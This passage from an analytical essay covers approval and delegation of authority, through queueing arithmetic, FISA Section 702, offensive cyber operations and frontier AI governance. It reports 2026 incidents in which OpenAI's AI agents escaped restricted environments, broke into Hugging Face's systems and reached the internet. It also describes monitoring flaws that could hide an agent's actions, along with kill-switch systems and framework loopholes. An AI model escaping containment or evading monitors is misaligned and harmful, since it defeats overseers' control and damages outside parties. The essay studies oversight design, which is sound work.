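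All this assumes that the principal expects to gain from a proposal she knows nothing about. Aghion and Tirole add in a footnote that if one of the projects would harm her, she can use her formal authority even when uninformed, by refusing to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out with evidence she can verify. An approver who says no by default can therefore keep real authority under pressure if checking the evidence takes much less work than producing it. Without evidence that is easy to check, she has to let cases pile up or approve them unread.

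### The arithmetic of a backlog

Suppose that one body has to approve every case and reviews them one at a time. Each review takes exactly three weeks, and cases arrive at random, on average one every four weeks. The body is busy only 75 per cent of the time, but the average case still waits 4.5 weeks before its review begins, because cases sometimes arrive close together.

A standard result in queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, gives this figure:

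mean wait = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

Here λ is the arrival rate, a quarter of a case per week, and S is the review time. E means the average, so E[S²], the average squared review time, is 9. The term ρ = λE[S] is the share of the body's time that cases take up, which is 0.75. The mean wait is therefore 2.25 divided by 0.5, or 4.5 weeks.

The wait grows much faster than the workload. If a case arrives every 3.5 weeks instead of every four, the mean wait doubles to nine weeks, and at one every 3.25 weeks it doubles again to 18. Uneven review times also lengthen the wait. If half the reviews took one week and half took five, the average would still be three weeks, but the mean wait in the original example would rise from 4.5 to 6.5 weeks because the long reviews hold up everything behind them.

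At one case every two weeks, ρ is 1.5 and no stable average exists. Three cases arrive every six weeks and the body finishes two, so the backlog grows without limit. After a year, about nine cases are unfinished and a new one waits roughly six months. By then, a case that nobody considered urgent when it arrived may have become urgent, so volume can produce urgency. The same calculation would apply to a body that had to approve every update to an AI model.

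There are four ways out, and the table applies each to the overloaded body.

| Way out | Change | Mean wait | What happens to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | A second body takes half the cases | 4.5 weeks | Every case still gets a full review, at twice the cost |
| Shallower review | Each review takes 1.5 weeks | 2.25 weeks | Every case gets half the scrutiny |
| Fewer cases | Only half the cases need approval | 4.5 weeks for those | Someone has to sort the cases, and the rest go ahead unreviewed |
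| Standing permission | The body approves a whole category in advance | None | The body sees the rules but not the individual cases |

Adding reviewers is the only one of these options that keeps the original scrutiny of every case. It works because the two bodies divide the cases. If both had to review every case, the queue would be no shorter, and each might leave the work to the other. Aghion and Tirole find such free riding when several principals share the benefit of checking, unless the burden of checking rises very steeply with effort. Standing permission takes the least effort and is the only option that removes the wait for every case, so it appeals to an overloaded approver as well as to the applicants.

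### Yearly certifications for foreign surveillance

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) required American intelligence agencies to get a court order for each target of electronic surveillance within its scope. A judge had to find probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent and was using the telephone line or other facility to be monitored. In 2007, Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, asked Congress to change this.

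McConnell (2007) argued in *Statement for the Record* that technology had brought cases under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that its drafters had meant to leave out. When the act passed in 1978, most international calls travelled by radio or satellite, which it largely exempted. By 2007 most went through fibre-optic cables, which it covered, so agencies often needed a court order to listen to a foreigner in a foreign country. Language and subject experts were writing applications for these orders instead of analysing what the agencies had collected. McConnell opposed simply hiring more people because he thought the procedure did little to protect Americans' privacy in these cases.

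The argument was mainly about volume, but the campaign for the change also relied on urgency. A lawmaker at a House hearing that September recalled that McConnell had publicly described a backlog and claimed it put the country in a "heightened state of danger" (*FISA Hearing*). McConnell had asked for authority to cover foreign targets "in a block", without individual findings of probable cause. On 1 August, senators introduced a bill that gave him most of what he wanted, and it became law on 5 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 110-55, the Protect America Act of 2007*.

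McConnell put the burden at 200 hours of work for each application, a figure that the ACLU's *Parsing McConnell's FISA Lies* (2007) called wrong. When a member of Congress raised the number with him in the *Hearing of the House Committee on the Judiciary*, he replied that his real point was that the law required warrants for foreigners abroad at all.

Congress could have tried to reduce the number of cases by exempting only communications between foreigners. McConnell opposed this because the agencies would still have needed court approval for foreign targets. The record of another hearing, *Hearing of the House Select Intelligence Committee*, shows part of the difficulty. Some foreign targets contact people in the United States, and it may not be clear at first which of their communications are with people there. The exemption would help little if someone had to investigate each case to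 find out whether it applied.

The 2007 law soon expired, and in 2008 Congress passed a longer-lasting version, Section 702. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes how it worked. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote a certification setting out how agencies would choose targets, limit the handling of Americans' information and search what they had collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could order changes or approve the certification for up to a year. Agencies then chose individual targets themselves, but only foreigners they reasonably believed to be abroad. Surveillance of people inside the United States still required individual orders.

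Individual review could no longer cover the volume of surveillance. For 2017, HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities* gives 1,437 orders based on probable cause and an estimated 129,080 targets under Section 702. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) puts the targets at 291,824 in 2024 and 349,823 in 2025. At McConnell's disputed figure of 200 hours per application, applications for all the 2025 targets would take about 70 million hours, or a year's work for about 35,000 people. Even at 20 hours each, they would take about 3,500 people a year.

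These figures overstate the case for the yearly system, because they come from a period when agencies could add a target without a court order. Agencies would have chosen fewer targets if they had to write an application for each one. High volume was a reason to grant standing permission, but that permission probably also led agencies to add more targets, which makes a return to individual orders look less practical each year.

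### Taking some surveillance authority back

Section 702 surveillance also collects the messages of Americans who are in contact with foreign targets. The FBI and other agencies can search this data for a particular American without a warrant, and Congress has tried hardest to tighten control over these searches. In 2024 it wrote many of the FBI's existing internal controls into law and largely ended searches made only to find evidence of ordinary crimes. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. ODNI attributes the lower level largely to technical and policy controls and to greater caution among staff.

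Authority therefore moved up, but only within the FBI. Many lawmakers want a court to approve these searches, arguing that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, calls for it. KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026) quotes Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, who argues that investigators should not need a separate warrant to use information the government has already collected. In April 2026 the House passed a bill without a warrant requirement. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the bill would have had FBI attorneys instead of supervisors approve searches, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up.

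Volume is a much weaker objection to requiring warrants for searches than it was a few years ago. In 2022 the FBI made about 83 searches for every probable-cause order the court had issued in 2017. By 2025 the ratio was about five to one. Requiring court approval for each search would still add a lot of work, but it no longer looks impossible.

But the count may be too low. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* relays press reports that a court, in a ruling of 17 March 2026, objected to filters that let analysts narrow results to one American's messages without the approval, written reasons and records that the law required. If the FBI didn't record such filtering as searches, some of the fall since 2022 may not be real. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* reports that supporters and critics of the 2024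 law, which made 56 changes, disagree about how to interpret the numbers.

The court ordered the government to rebuild the filters but approved another year of collection. The government had a large stake in that approval, since it claims that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). Aghion and Tirole's "contingent delegation" describes the position of a reviewer like this. The agent may begin without prior approval, and the principal can stop him later, but stopping him is very disruptive, so she does it only if she discovers a substantial loss. A judge who refuses a certification stops a whole category of surveillance, rather than the surveillance of one target that an individual application covers, so she is more likely to order repairs and let collection continue.

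Congress had a stronger check because Section 702 would expire unless lawmakers renewed it. On 11 June 2026 the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, and the law lapsed the next day. Collection continued because the transition rules keep an existing approval in force until it expires, in this case in March 2027. In November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, though he warned that companies might start refusing to cooperate.

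If Congress does nothing before the approval runs out, the agencies will generally have to seek individual orders again. Authority would then return to the court, the original approver, more completely than it usually does. In June, however, the chairmen of two Senate committees urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would move the authority from the court to the president instead. By mid-November members of both parties were trying to restore Section 702, and Congress had not decided whether to attach it to the annual defence bill.

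### Offensive cyber operations after 2018

The government also removed an approval step for offensive cyber operations, such as breaking into a foreign computer network to disrupt it, and the stated reason was almost entirely speed. Under President Obama, the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-20* governed these operations through an elaborate process involving several departments. It went to 18 officials, including the secretaries of state, commerce and energy. They didn't necessarily all have a say in each operation, but the list gives an idea of how many interests the process had to accommodate.

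President Trump replaced PPD-20 in August 2018 with a classified memorandum, NSPM-13. Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, later said it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defence for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. According to Lawfare's *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*, whoever received the authority could make coordination and approval decisions that would otherwise have gone to the National Security Council.

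The delegation freed the military from a lengthy approval process only for actions below the "use of force", or below a level that would cause death, destruction or significant economic effects, according to unnamed people familiar with the policy. *The Washington Post* cited them in a passage that PJ Media (2018) reprinted. The limit resembles the line Eisenhower drew between shooting down a bomber and attacking a city.

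John Bolton, the national security adviser who promoted the change, wrote in his memoir that the approval process was "frozen solid" when he arrived. CyberScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says* reports that Grant Schneider, a White House cybersecurity official, called the new process much quicker. Borghard and Lonergan, scholars at the Army Cyber Institute, describe another reason for the change that had little to do with time. Cyber Command had become a full combatant command in May 2018, and the reported logic was that its head should have authority comparable to other combatant commanders'.

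Bolton complained that a committee was slow, which is a different problem from an attack that leaves no time to consult one. Aghion and Tirole note that conflicts of interest among several principals can make a veto more likely, so even an operation that isn't urgent can stall. A president could have set the departments a deadline for objections without giving their decision to the Defense Department. Because the memorandum and most of the operations are secret, outsiders can hardly judge how many operations could not have waited.

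MeriTalk reports that Congress waited more than 17 months to see NSPM-13, which set out what the president had delegated. After reading it, Jim Langevin, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place". His judgement is some evidence that they were, since he came from the opposing party, but voters could not read the text themselves.

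When President Biden's staff reviewed the memorandum, supporters of the delegation worried that other departments, particularly State, would regain influence and slow operations down. In May 2022 the Republican congressman Mike Gallagher urged Biden to leave it unchanged because of the "speed and agility" it allowed (WisPolitics, *U.S. Rep. Gallagher*, 2022). According to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*, the revision Biden was then about to approve kept broad authority with the Pentagon. It added a documented procedure for other agencies to challenge operations that concerned them. The agencies regained a right to object, but the military did not have to resume seeking their approval for every operation.

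A more recent presidential memorandum, on transnational cyber-enabled crime, extends the approach. According to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, a law firm's guide, the memorandum's review process resembles the one in NSPM-13 but opens some previously off-limits operations to private companies. The companies still need the government's express written approval before they act.

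## Which frontier AI decisions cannot wait?

A company can work fast overall and still make many decisions that could wait a few weeks with little loss. Outsiders can sort some frontier AI decisions by urgency because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, interrupted its own work several times in 2026 and published details. It was able to delay training and releases by days or weeks. But when its AI systems broke out of restricted environments, it had at most hours, and sometimes perhaps only minutes, to stop them safely.

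### How often the lead changes

The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that another model overtook it in February 2024 and that the lead has changed 17 times since then. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the longest lead after GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

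The index is only a rough guide to how often developers release models. It omits every release that didn't take the lead, and it may count a company replacing its own leading model. Nobody appears to publish a complete tally for the main developers. OpenAI alone made at least three major releases in the first nine months of 2026: its first model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, in February; GPT-5.6 Sol; and GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

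Much less is public about work inside the companies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions a "significant number" of paused research jobs but gives no total for the company's training runs. No developer seems to have published a count of its internal updates or of its checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved partway through training.

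OpenAI could probably now count its own research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central system, announced in November, that gives every research job a unique number before the job can use a model. An approval body would need such figures to know how many reviewers to hire, since the length of its queue depends on how often cases arrive.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused the research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each type of job before letting it resume.

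On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's safety framework, for capabilities that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed Astra's development and told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

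On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, so the hold lasted at least ten days. Astra came out six days after the restart.

The next interruption came on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. The 11 days are counted from the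 incident, so the wider pause, which OpenAI decided on afterwards, may have been slightly shorter.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, and the company fixed these before it resumed training. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified this.

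OpenAI also held back a finished or nearly finished successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still cited it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The company conceded that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

Each pause began with a stop decision, and training could resume only after a start decision. OpenAI was under commercial pressure to resume quickly, and in August it may have resumed too soon. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

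### What the delays cost

OpenAI wrote in August that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It said monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

The index gives a rough idea of the lost progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, if the two-week pause had stopped all progress at OpenAI, the company would have lost about 0.6 of a point, and the 11-day halt would have lost it a little under 0.5. The real loss could have been smaller, because smaller-scale training continued in August, or larger, because many jobs stayed on hold after the two weeks and engineers had to rebuild the systems that ran them.

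Together the two pauses lasted 25 days, about half the time a typical leading model stays in first place. That is long enough for a company to lose first place to a rival, but a delay of that length matters much less in a race between countries. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Even if every American developer had paused for 25 days, the United States would have lost only about a fifth of its smallest lead.

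OpenAI also paused without assurance that its competitors would do the same. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

This is good evidence that a leading developer can hold back a training run or a release for several weeks and stay in business. It is weaker evidence about delays that someone else imposes, because OpenAI chose when to stop and which work to exempt, and it released its new flagship between the two pauses. An outside approver might take longer or block a run at a worse moment. A few weeks of delay in one year also cannot show what a six-month delay would do.

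### Halting a run within minutes

OpenAI wrote after the July attack that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". In August it published its first targets, which included alerting staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detected worrying activity. If the system found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the on-call teams had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. A run could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, even if everyone met the targets.

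The September incident tested these arrangements a month later, and nearly all the delay in stopping the run came after the breach was detected. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

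In November OpenAI announced Control Room, the central system that numbers research jobs. Before a model produces output for a job, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. When Control Room receives an instruction to stop a job, the job loses access to model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request is refused, so work stops rather than continuing unsupervised.

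CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automatic monitor has decided to stop the job, and that OpenAI has published neither independent tests nor figures on how often it has used the system. Control Room would have fixed the failed automatic stop in September, but perhaps not the confusion about whether to intervene.

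Some emergencies leave more time. OpenAI replayed the July incident through its improved monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Staff could have consulted several people in that time. However, OpenAI ran this test itself on an incident it already understood, and a more capable model might cause damage much sooner. Staff who receive an alert can't know how much time they have, so they have reason to stop the run before investigating.

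OpenAI's procedures reflect this difference. A research job in which a model acts as an agent can't start without an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is acceptably safe. A single researcher or a monitoring system can tell Control Room to end the job. Eisenhower had to give advance permission for an act that could kill thousands of people, because an enemy set the deadline. In AI research, the decisions with the shortest deadlines are mostly about stopping work, and stopping it by mistake usually wastes only some computing time.

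### A rival's lead and a defender's emergency

The case against waiting is much stronger if AI speeds up AI research, because a developer could use a better model to build the next one sooner, and use that one to go faster still. There are signs that developers have begun to use AI this way. On 6 September OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

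If a developer's speed depends only on how good its current models are, a two-week pause leaves it exactly two weeks behind where it would have been from then on. But as progress speeds up, more of it happens in those two weeks. At 15 index points a year, two weeks of progress amount to about 0.6 of a point. If progress became ten times faster, they would amount to nearly six points, as much as the frontier now gains in four and a half months. A pause that hardly matters today could then set a developer back by more than the smallest lead American models have had over Chinese ones.

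The gap in time could grow too. A rival that pulls ahead may attract customers, researchers and investment, which would let it buy more chips and speed up further. The slower developer would then fall more than two weeks behind.

The index does not show that any of this has happened on that scale. The figure of 3.1 days measures how much agent work OpenAI uses, and a day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a day of a researcher's. Faster research would also make mistakes more serious, because a badly behaved model might help build its successor before anyone noticed. On the day OpenAI published its figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, well enough to keep growing its models at full speed.

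Compounding is therefore a good reason to make approval quick and to re-estimate the loss from a delay as research speeds up. On the 2026 figures, it does not yet justify starting a large run without waiting a few days for a second opinion.

Cyber defenders could face a more immediate emergency. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that more capable models can strengthen defences against hacking but also make attacks faster and larger. If criminals were using a powerful model to break into hospitals, the hospitals might need an equally powerful one to find and repair the weaknesses first, and each day spent reviewing that model's release would give the attackers more time.

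Starting a new training run would hardly help, because it would probably finish too late. The urgent decision would be whether to give more people access to an existing model, which need not mean releasing it to everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI launched Astra, it planned to give only a handful of partners the model's most advanced hacking abilities. A developer and its second approver could agree on such a list before an attack, along with the conditions for adding to it. Fortune also noted that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so the company has a commercial reason, as well as a public one, to describe defenders' needs as urgent.

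### The missile question in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over who should decide how the military used Claude. Anthropic's terms ruled out surveillance of American citizens and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding to. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses".

One argument concerned a decision that could not wait. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to imagine that hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help to stop them. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse because of its rule on autonomous weapons.

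The two sides disagree about what Amodei answered. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. In a *Washington Post* account carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), his answer ended "we'd work it out". An Anthropic spokesman called the claim "patently false" and said every version of the contract language the company had proposed would allow missile defence. People familiar with Anthropic's view also said it had offered an exception for this purpose.

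No public recording settles the matter, and reports differ even on what the question was. Landymore's *Anthropic Blowout With Military Involved Use of Claude for Incoming Nuclear Strike* relays the *Post*'s version, in which the missile carried a nuclear warhead. According to SecurityWeek, Michael later gave his own version on a podcast, in which there were 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He was explaining why the military needed AI for Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system.

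Nobody could telephone a company for permission with 90 seconds left, and if Anthropic's account is accurate, the two sides never disagreed about that. The exception Anthropic proposed would have given advance consent for a narrow defensive act, much like Eisenhower's air-defence permission of 1956. In a meeting with Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, on 24 February, Amodei repeated that Claude could be used to automate missile defence.

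The Pentagon still wanted far more, and gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to accept all lawful uses or, as Fortune (2026) reported, lose a $200 million contract. A senior official also threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to serve national defence. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. Amodei argued that AI could now combine scattered public data, such as location and browsing records, into a detailed picture of any citizen's life. Michael called him a liar with a "God complex" who wanted personal control of the military.

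The Pentagon had a serious argument. An official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," meaning that commanders can't stop mid-operation to check whether a contract covers what they need. A list of exceptions will always miss something. Other automated defences, such as those against drone swarms, might also have only seconds to act. Officials added that the law already limited what the military could do. Many people would also rather have elected governments set such limits than companies.

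However, a missile attack is a poor reason to lift a ban on domestic surveillance, because surveillance rarely has to begin within 90 seconds. The argument over general terms had already lasted more than two months when the Pentagon set its deadline. Albergotti cites the legal publication Lawfare's view that Congress, rather than a defence secretary and a chief executive, should make these rules. Congress would be slow, but the rules for using Claude are much less urgent than an order to the crew of a missile battery.

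President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology. Business Today later referred to a continuing "Pentagon blacklist" in a headline about Anthropic expanding its work with another part of the government.

### What can be undone

A reversible decision needs less scrutiny beforehand. Eisenhower's commanders could recall a bomber but not a missile. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it, and Raj reports that OpenAI already has systems for doing so. Withdrawal prevents further use, but it cannot repair a network already attacked with the model's help.

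Publishing a model's weights is much closer to launching a missile. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release of an open-weight model. One reason he gave was that the weights could not be recalled once published. Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the company had already delayed the model by a month. The second delay had no end date. If a company facing competition could postpone an irreversible step indefinitely, a second approver could reasonably ask for a few weeks.

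The table below compares the main decisions. OpenAI's record supports the rows on training, release and halting a run, but the times for defenders and missile defence are estimates.

| Decision | How long it can wait | What can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Start or resume a large training run | Days to weeks | The developer can stop it, but loses money and time |
| Publish a model's weights | Weeks, possibly months | Nothing, once others have copies |
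| Release a model through the company's servers | Weeks | Access, but not harm already done |
| Give defenders a stronger model during an attack | Perhaps hours or days | Access, but not what users have already done with it |
| Fire at an incoming missile | Seconds or minutes | Nothing |
| Halt a run that has escaped its limits | Minutes to hours | The developer can resume the run |

A quick halt can't replace care at the start. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to capabilities whose harms would be "instantaneous or irremediable". Even a 35-second stop comes too late for an instantaneous harm. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and no later pause could undo that activity.

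Stopping can also cause losses. A paused run can normally continue from a checkpoint, but OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had reached the internet in September, even though its training had correctly penalised the behaviour. The company lost whatever it had spent on that run. Shutting down a model already in use could cause much greater losses. If a hospital or an air-defence unit relied on it during an attack, a false alarm that shut it down could let the attack succeed. It is therefore easier to justify letting one person halt a research run than letting one person shut down a model on which other people's safety depends.

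## Who can approve a frontier model now, and what do the exceptions change?

OpenAI and Anthropic approve their own models. Each has staff who assess whether a model is safe enough, and a body outside management that can examine executives' decisions. But neither company's published rules require an outsider's consent before it trains, uses or releases a model, so the exceptions in those rules mostly widen a freedom the companies already have.

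### OpenAI's chain of approval

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out who would decide whether a model was too dangerous to develop or release. A technical team measured the danger and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company. The group's chair sent the case and a recommendation to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designated, who made the final decision. The board of directors could reverse it.

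OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps this order. The advisory group can recommend a release, more tests or stronger safeguards, and the leadership can accept or reject its advice. Both versions also let the leadership decide without the group, so that the group cannot "filibuster". This rule is reasonable in one respect, because if the leadership had to wait for advice, the group would gain an unintended veto by never finishing its review, and it could delay a safety measure as easily as a release. OpenAI could have prevented that by giving the group a deadline, but the rule as written lets the chief executive skip the advice at any time and for any reason.

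Both versions also have an emergency clause, which is much less worrying. When a severe risk develops quickly, the advisory group can fast-track a report while its chair arranges an immediate response with the leadership. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2023, the technical team discovers a better way of prompting a model and expects the next model to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability within six months. The team asks for the fast track, the chief executive agrees, and OpenAI stops training the next model until it has adequate safeguards. This clause speeds up a decision to stop, whereas the emergency rule of 1956 gave weapons to the people who declared the emergency. An executive in a hurry to release a model would not need the clause, because the rule against filibusters already lets him go ahead.

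The 2025 revision also kept the board's power to reverse a decision, but it gives the board less help in using that power. In 2023 OpenAI promised the directors a monthly report on risks and relevant documents without their having to ask, and the leadership was to consult them when it chose the advisory group. The 2025 version mentions neither the monthly report nor the consultation. The board's Safety and Security Committee is to have "visibility into processes" and can demand reports when it needs them, but its members must first suspect that something is wrong. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board has kept its formal authority but is probably less likely to be informed in time to exercise real authority.

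OpenAI also dropped its commitment to yearly safety drills. Under the 2023 framework, the drills were meant to prepare the company for fast-moving emergencies and test how its response would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". OpenAI said in 2025 that it was moving to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack its models and defences. This may well find more technical flaws than a yearly drill, but it does not test whether managers would halt a profitable launch.

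The revision strengthened other parts of the process by adding a written report on each covered model's safeguards and letting employees request a summary of the test results and of the group's advice. Any employee can report a suspected breach. These changes make it harder for the leadership to ignore the rules without colleagues noticing, but they don't give any colleague the power to stop the leadership from doing so.

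### What frequent releases did to the reviews

OpenAI gave the pace of its releases as one of four reasons for rewriting the framework in 2025. It said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and with less training than before, so its testing had to scale. It described a growing set of automated tests that could keep up, with experts periodically checking that the tests measured the right things.

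Under this system, every covered model goes through the automated tests before release. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a dangerous level. If the model stays below all of these scores, the advisory group may conclude that nothing more is needed. If it reaches any of them, the group can treat the model as dangerous and require safeguards, or order a deep dive, which might include attacks on the model by human experts or laboratory studies. Most models therefore get only a short review.

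This is a sensible way to use scarce expert time, provided the short tests rarely miss anything. Critics doubted that the reviews were still careful enough. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the new framework came out shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". This is plausible, because an automated test can finish overnight what would take a person weeks. But only OpenAI could compare the results of the earlier, longer reviews with those of the shorter ones.

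Many changes need no review of their own under OpenAI's framework. The framework covers each new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, AI agents that substantially extend what its systems can do (even if only employees use them), and large changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights. It covers smaller updates and compact models derived from larger ones only if capability has risen unexpectedly and significantly. When the framework applies, OpenAI can reuse safeguards it has already assessed, and it expects most releases to need few new ones.

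This amounts to standing permission for the exempt updates, and the danger is that small changes add up. If each update raised a model's success rate at some dangerous task by 4 per cent of its previous value, 12 updates would raise it by 60 per cent, though none would look significant on its own. The 2023 framework guarded against this better because it called for new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled, including during training. A cumulative threshold like that can trigger testing after many small steps, even when a rule about each step would not. Under the 2025 version, someone has to notice that an exempt update needs testing. If it's unclear whether the framework applies, the advisory group decides.

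### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a clause about competitors, under the heading "Marginal risk", that the 2023 version lacked. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

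The argument for the clause is that safeguards on one company's model achieve little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. If OpenAI kept its safeguards in that case, it would lose customers and hardly make anyone safer. The clause also has better protections than most of the permissions Eisenhower gave, because anyone could read it before OpenAI used it, and OpenAI would have to announce its use.

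Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI and another careful company both stand at 8 when a third developer releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards worth 3. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 4, and so could the other company if it had the same clause. Neither could go below the third developer, so the clause would prevent a race to zero, but the least careful developer would set the floor for both.

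The condition about overall risk ought to stop such a fall, but whether it would depends on how OpenAI calculates the added risk. A second source of dangerous help adds less risk than the first, and a third adds less again. Each company might correctly conclude that its own contribution was small, while all of them together made such help much cheaper and easier to find. OpenAI would also make this judgment alone, since the framework does not require anyone outside the company to confirm what the rival did or how much risk the change would add.

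Rivals can also affect ordinary releases, though less conspicuously, because the advisory group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and those models' known safeguards. The duty to make a public announcement is part of the marginal-risk clause. If the group found a model's safeguards sufficient partly because similar models were already available, OpenAI might not have lowered any requirement, and so might have nothing to announce.

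RBC-Ukraine reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that all leading developers prove they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI pointed out that it had paused training in September even though this hurt its competitive position. A shared threshold would remove much of the reason for a competitor clause, because there would be fewer careless rivals to respond to. But somebody would have to check each company's proof, and if the companies did this themselves, the present arrangement would continue.

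### The rewrite OpenAI promised

The 2025 framework is strictest about models at the critical level. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for that level, it must "halt further development". The framework stated that OpenAI had no model at that level and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

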